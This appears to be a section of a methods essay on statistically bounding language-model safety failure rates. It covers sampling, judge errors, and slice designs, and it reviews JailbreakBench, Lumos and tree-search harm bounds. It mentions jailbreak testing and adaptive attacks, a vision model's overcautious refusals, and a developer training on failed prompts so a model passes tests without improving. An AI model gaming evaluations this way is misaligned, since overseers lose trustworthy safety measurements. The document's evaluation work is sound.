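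An interval for generalized accuracy treats the questions as random draws from the wider population. For a list that experts wrote by hand, this is an assumption, and the evaluator can't test it by asking the same experts for more prompts. If none of the experts thought of requests disguised as fiction, their next 100 prompts may leave out such requests too.

### Separate prompts and repeated answers

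Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. Collecting repeated answers reveals this variation, but it is a poor substitute for testing more prompts. Suppose a system always fails on 5% of the prompts in a slice and never on the rest. An evaluator who draws ten prompts and collects 100 answers to each has a 60% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, treating the answers as 1,000 independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, far below the true 5%. Counting only the ten prompts as independent tests gives a bound of 26%.

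With m prompts and k answers to each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

(variance between prompts)/m + (variance within prompts)/(m·k).

More answers per prompt reduce only the second term. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, the m·k answers are equivalent to about m·k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones. With ten prompts, 100 answers to each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

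NIST separated the two kinds of variation on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The tested models averaged about 83% accuracy on both a task about tables of data and a task about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task, but their accuracy varied more between questions, so repeating the same questions would be less useful there. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which analyses repeated runs of the same benchmark prompts, adjusts for each prompt separately in its statistical models so that repeated answers don't count as independent observations.

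The simplest valid design is to draw prompts at random from the slice and collect one answer to each. Every test then fails with a probability equal to the slice's average failure rate, whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread across all. If users can retry, the evaluator may prefer to collect ten answers per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful. The bound then applies to the share of prompts that fail under this stricter standard.

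Sampling several answers to each prompt is more useful if the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts. For a given average failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is highest when every prompt on the list has the same failure rate. After ten harmless answers to each of 100 listed prompts, the evaluator can therefore report an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate over that list.

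Different prompts can also be near-copies. If 107 prompts come from 20 randomly chosen templates, and only the template determines whether the system fails, the evaluator has run 20 independent tests. With no failures, the bound is 14% instead of 2.8%. As with several tool-call arguments from one episode, the evaluator can use one prompt per template, or count a template as a failure if any of its prompts fails.

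### Errors by an automated judge

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and responses. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts most often, but it wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless examples and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. These judges are now old, but evaluators have to allow for both kinds of error with any judge.

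A judge that flags 11.6% of harmless answers would report about 12 failures in 107 tests even if the system never failed, so the evaluator couldn't show that the failure rate is below 5%. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary refusals, because 100 of the 300 examples used to measure it were harmless ones chosen to resemble harmful ones. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms.

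That review doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge misses a share m of failures, and U is an upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures, the true rate can be as high as U/(1−m). A bound of 5% becomes 5.3% if the judge misses 5.5% of failures and 12.8% if it misses 60.9%. The evaluator also has to allow for uncertainty in m. The published percentages correspond to six misses among 110 harmful examples, so the true miss rate could be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence. The evaluator then has to split the failure probability δ between the bound on m and the bound on the confirmed failure rate.

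The judge's miss rate may also differ between slices. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers in Welsh, a 5% bound on the Welsh failure rate becomes 10%, even if the judge is excellent in English. To test the judge in Welsh, the evaluator needs harmful Welsh answers labelled by people. A safe system produces few harmful answers, so they may have to come from a less safe model, whose answers could be easier or harder to judge.

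Adding prompts reduces random error but not consistent bias. The UK AI Security Institute reports that automated judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family, and can favour long answers or particular styles and keywords. It proposes a Bayesian model that estimates the quality of the judge and the tested system together.

When a judge grades a batch of answers in one session, its successive verdicts can also depend on each other. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models this dependence using the probabilities that one verdict follows another. In a check on 100 new batches, the model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of 36 of these probabilities. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by starting a new session for each answer.

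### A design for 12 slices

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a system's failure rate is at most 5% in each of 12 hazard categories, with 95% confidence that all 12 claims are true. The Bonferroni correction gives each category a δ of 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.0042 is 107, so the evaluator needs to test 107 prompts in each category, or 1,284 in total, and observe no failures. People could read every answer in about 64 hours, at three minutes each.

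A single claim about the overall failure rate would need only 59 prompts without a failure. But with 12 equally common categories, each would get about five prompts, and the system could fail almost 60% of the time in one category without exceeding 5% overall.

The requirement of no failures is hard to meet, even for a good system. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in every category, the chance of no failures in 1,284 tests would be only 28%. The evaluator can plan to allow a few failures by testing more prompts:

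| Failures allowed per slice | Prompts per slice | Prompts in total | Chance that all 12 slices pass if each true rate is 0.1% | Chance that one slice passes if its true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 107 | 1,284 | 28% | 34% |
| 1 | 150 | 1,800 | 88% | 56% |
| 2 | 187 | 2,244 | 99% | 71% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before seeing any results. Suppose the evaluator plans for 107 prompts, sees one failure, and then adds 43 prompts to use the second row. A slice with a true failure rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 0.41% to 0.67%, above its share of δ.

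The limits can differ between categories. Lowering the limit for one category to 1%, with the same share of δ, raises its minimum number of prompts from 107 to 546.

### Sampling a rare slice

If a slice makes up 1% of the sampling frame, getting 107 prompts from it takes an average of about 10,700 draws from the whole frame, compared with 107 draws from the slice itself. For a 95% chance of getting that many, an evaluator sampling from the whole frame needs about 12,500 draws.

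Direct sampling requires a way to find the slice's members. An evaluator might search a log with a classifier that recognises malware requests, but if the classifier finds 70% of them, the results cover only that 70%. A 5% bound on the failure rate among recognised requests would allow a failure rate of up to 33.5% in the whole slice, because the system might fail on every request the classifier missed.

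After sampling each slice directly, the evaluator has to weight each slice's failure rate by its share of real use to estimate the overall failure rate. Pooling the raw counts would give too much weight to a slice that has 1% of the traffic but supplies a twelfth of the tests.

### A reserve for slices found during testing

While reading the results, the evaluator may notice a slice that wasn't on the list, such as requests written as computer code. Like any slice found by searching, it needs a written rule that defines it and tests on fresh prompts, and these tests need their own share of δ.

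The evaluator can plan for this by dividing δ into 15 shares, 12 for the named slices and three for slices found later. Each slice then needs 112 prompts without a failure instead of 107. The named slices take 1,344 prompts, and the later slices could take up to 336 more. The evaluator should set aside a budget for these extra tests rather than collect the prompts in advance, because nobody knows yet which prompts will be needed. A random sample collected in advance would have to contain about 11,200 prompts to include 112 from a slice with 1% of the traffic.

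If the search finds more than three suspicious slices, the evaluator can test the three where failures would do the most harm and report the others as suspected problems, without bounding their failure rates.

### Retesting after a change

A bound applies to the tested system and to the population the prompts came from. The table shows which bounds still apply after a change and what the evaluator has to retest.

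| Change | Bounds that still apply | New tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slices become more or less common | The bound for every slice | None, but the evaluator recalculates the overall bound |
| Users make new kinds of requests within a slice | The bounds for the other slices | Fresh prompts from the changed slice |
| A new slice appears | The bounds for the listed slices | Prompts from the new slice, paid for from the reserve |
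| The developer changes the model, its instructions, a filter or the randomness of its answers | None | All slices |

The last row must also apply to small model updates, because Shire and Kim found that some updates multiplied a filter's false alarms while barely changing its ability to rank prompts.

If the developer trains the next version on the failed prompts, that version may pass them without improving on the rest of the slice. The evaluator should therefore keep the prompts secret or draw new ones for each version.

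Each round of testing also adds a chance of a false bound. Over four releases, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false bound can approach 20%. To limit that chance to 5% across all four releases, the evaluator has to divide δ by four again, which raises the minimum from 112 prompts per slice to 139.

### Ten prompts per category

Public benchmarks can be much smaller than this. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. If a model refuses all ten in a category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 26%. With one failure, the bound is 39%. The next table shows the bounds for categories of various sizes when the model has no failures.

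| Prompts in the category | Bound for one category | Bounds for ten categories at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 41% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 104 | 2.8% | 5.0% |

Differences between categories of ten behaviours are also unreliable. Suppose a model fails on three behaviours in one category and none in another. If three failures fell at random among the 20 behaviours in the two categories, all three would be in the same category 21% of the time.

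Chao and colleagues took 18% of their behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from two related collections, and wrote the remaining 55% themselves. They describe the set as representative, but it isn't a random sample from a defined population. The 26% bound therefore applies only to the average failure rate over the ten listed behaviours. Testing each behaviour with several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) gives more information about those ten behaviours but doesn't add new ones.

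The bound also depends on the attacks used. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed against an undefended model and reused on a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. An attacker who adapts to the defence may succeed more often.

### How evaluators report uncertainty

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, mostly for benchmarks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. The guide's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

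*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough items and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes red-team tests, refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A safety evaluator therefore can't rely on it to decide how strong a claim about one hazard category should be.

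Some evaluators use statistical models that combine results across categories. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present such a method for evaluations with a nested structure, such as repeated answers within tasks and tasks within subjects. The UK AI Security Institute, where they work, argues that conventional statistics often fall short with nested data, small samples and answers that vary randomly. NIST proposes a related approach and found that it often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, though it requires more assumptions. As with any partial pooling, part of that precision comes from data in other categories.

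The UK AI Security Institute has also released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computation. But a standard Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the results didn't influence the number of tests, and they did in the example where the evaluator added 43 prompts after a failure. An evaluator who stops early needs a bound designed for early stopping, such as an anytime-valid bound.

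Readers can calculate a bound for each category themselves if a report gives the number of prompts and failures in that category, the number of answers per prompt, and the judge's error rates. A percentage alone isn't enough, because the bound depends on the number of prompts. If a developer's system card, the safety document published with a model, gives a failure rate of 0% for a category, the upper bound is 26% with ten prompts and 0.1% with 3,000.

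### Certifying a distribution of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language that makes the sampling frame explicit. The evaluator writes a program that generates random prompts, and Lumos runs it many times to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of acceptable behaviour. The judge has to start a new session for each run and use the same criteria throughout, so that the results are independent and come from one distribution.

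One example program tests conversations built from a collection of harmful questions, in which questions with similar meanings are linked. The program picks a random question, then a question linked to it, then another linked to that one, and asks the model all three in a single conversation. The conversation counts as safe only if all three answers are safe. The answers within a conversation can influence each other, but each conversation is an independent test. The resulting bound applies to conversations generated by this program. A program that chose more extreme questions could give a very different failure rate for the same model.

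Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two older vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on simulated driving scenes. They drew 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers on two of the three tasks.

| Task | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
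| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Rain made both models worse at judging right turns and better at judging when to stop. For Llava, the average over these two tasks would be about 60% with or without rain, which would hide both changes. The intervals have no Bonferroni correction, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

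Qwen2-VL wrongly advised against right turns in rain in scenes where a turn was always possible. The paper's abstract calls these answers unsafe, but Chaudhary and colleagues describe them as excessively cautious when discussing the failures. Llava's failure to detect a barrier in the road is much more clearly dangerous. An evaluator who wants to bound the rate of dangerous answers needs a definition of failure that separates them from overcautious ones.

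### Bounds for each prompt within Lumos

In another experiment, Lumos used a program called Beaver to bound the probability that the model will keep an email address private. Beaver calculates a lower and an upper bound for each prompt without sampling answers. Beaver requires that an answer count as a violation once any part of it reveals private data. Lumos then averages the bounds over random prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. The result still applies to a distribution of prompts, but the evaluator no longer has to judge each prompt by one random answer.

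Chaudhary and colleagues combined each of ten base prompts from a collection of Enron emails with 50 random jailbreak prefixes. Averaged over the ten tests, the probability of keeping the address private was between 39% and 90% for a small Llama model and between 52% and 76% for Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters. The abstract's claim that Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private information comes from the upper limit of 76%.

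When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. They explain that these answers reflect the models' default settings for choosing words, while Beaver accounts for all possible answers. So 24% isn't an estimate of how often a user on the default settings would see a leak.

The 24% figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. Lumos used the empirical Bernstein method to account for sampling error. With 50 prompts and 95% confidence for both limits together, the standard formula gives a margin of at least 21 percentage points on each side, even if every prompt has the same result. An interval should be at least 42 points wide unless it is cut off at 0% or 100%, but Qwen-3's intervals averaged 24 points. Most of the ten intervals would have to be cut off, which would mean that Qwen-3 almost always leaked the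 address for some base prompts and almost never for others. That pattern doesn't fit well with the sampled answers, so the 24% needs an independent check.

### Lower bounds on harm for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. An evaluator could bound this probability by sampling answers and using the Clopper-Pearson method, but if harmful answers are very rare, the sample will probably contain none, which makes the lower bound zero.

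Their method instead searches the tree of possible answers. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each branch of the tree is a possible next token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a partial answer is already harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too and adds the partial answer's probability to a running total. The true probability of harm is at least this high, because the total includes only the harmful answers that the search has found.

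The search favours branches that are probable and that produce activations in the model similar to those of known harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker, but still valid. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, this bound has no failure probability δ.

As printed, however, the second stage of the algorithm doesn't remove a harmful branch from the search after counting it, so it could count the same branch again and the total could exceed the true probability. The bound is valid only if the program Nazeri and colleagues ran prevents this double counting.

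In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and the most random setting tested, the search gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 26%, which is what 12 harmless answers would give. The highest lower bound in any of the experiments was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, for a small Llama model asked how to rob a bank. The corresponding upper bound was 10%, so the true probability could be between about one in 750,000 and one in ten.

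Lower bounds like these can prove that a harmful answer is possible, but they can't prove that a model is safe. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model can't be certified for safety because of the harmful answers they found, but that follows only if the standard requires the probability of a harmful answer to be zero. A lower bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ doesn't show that the model exceeds a 5% limit, although a billion such requests would produce at least 1,300 harmful answers on average.

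The result also depends on the definition of harm and the randomness setting. For three of the four prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even if the rest of the answer was a warning. For Phi-4, the lower bound was zero at the least random setting.

The same tree could in principle give an upper bound on the failure rate, which is 1 minus the total probability of all completed harmless answers. To prove a 5% limit for one prompt, the search would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of 95%. Sampling 59 answers without a failure gives the same limit at 95% confidence.
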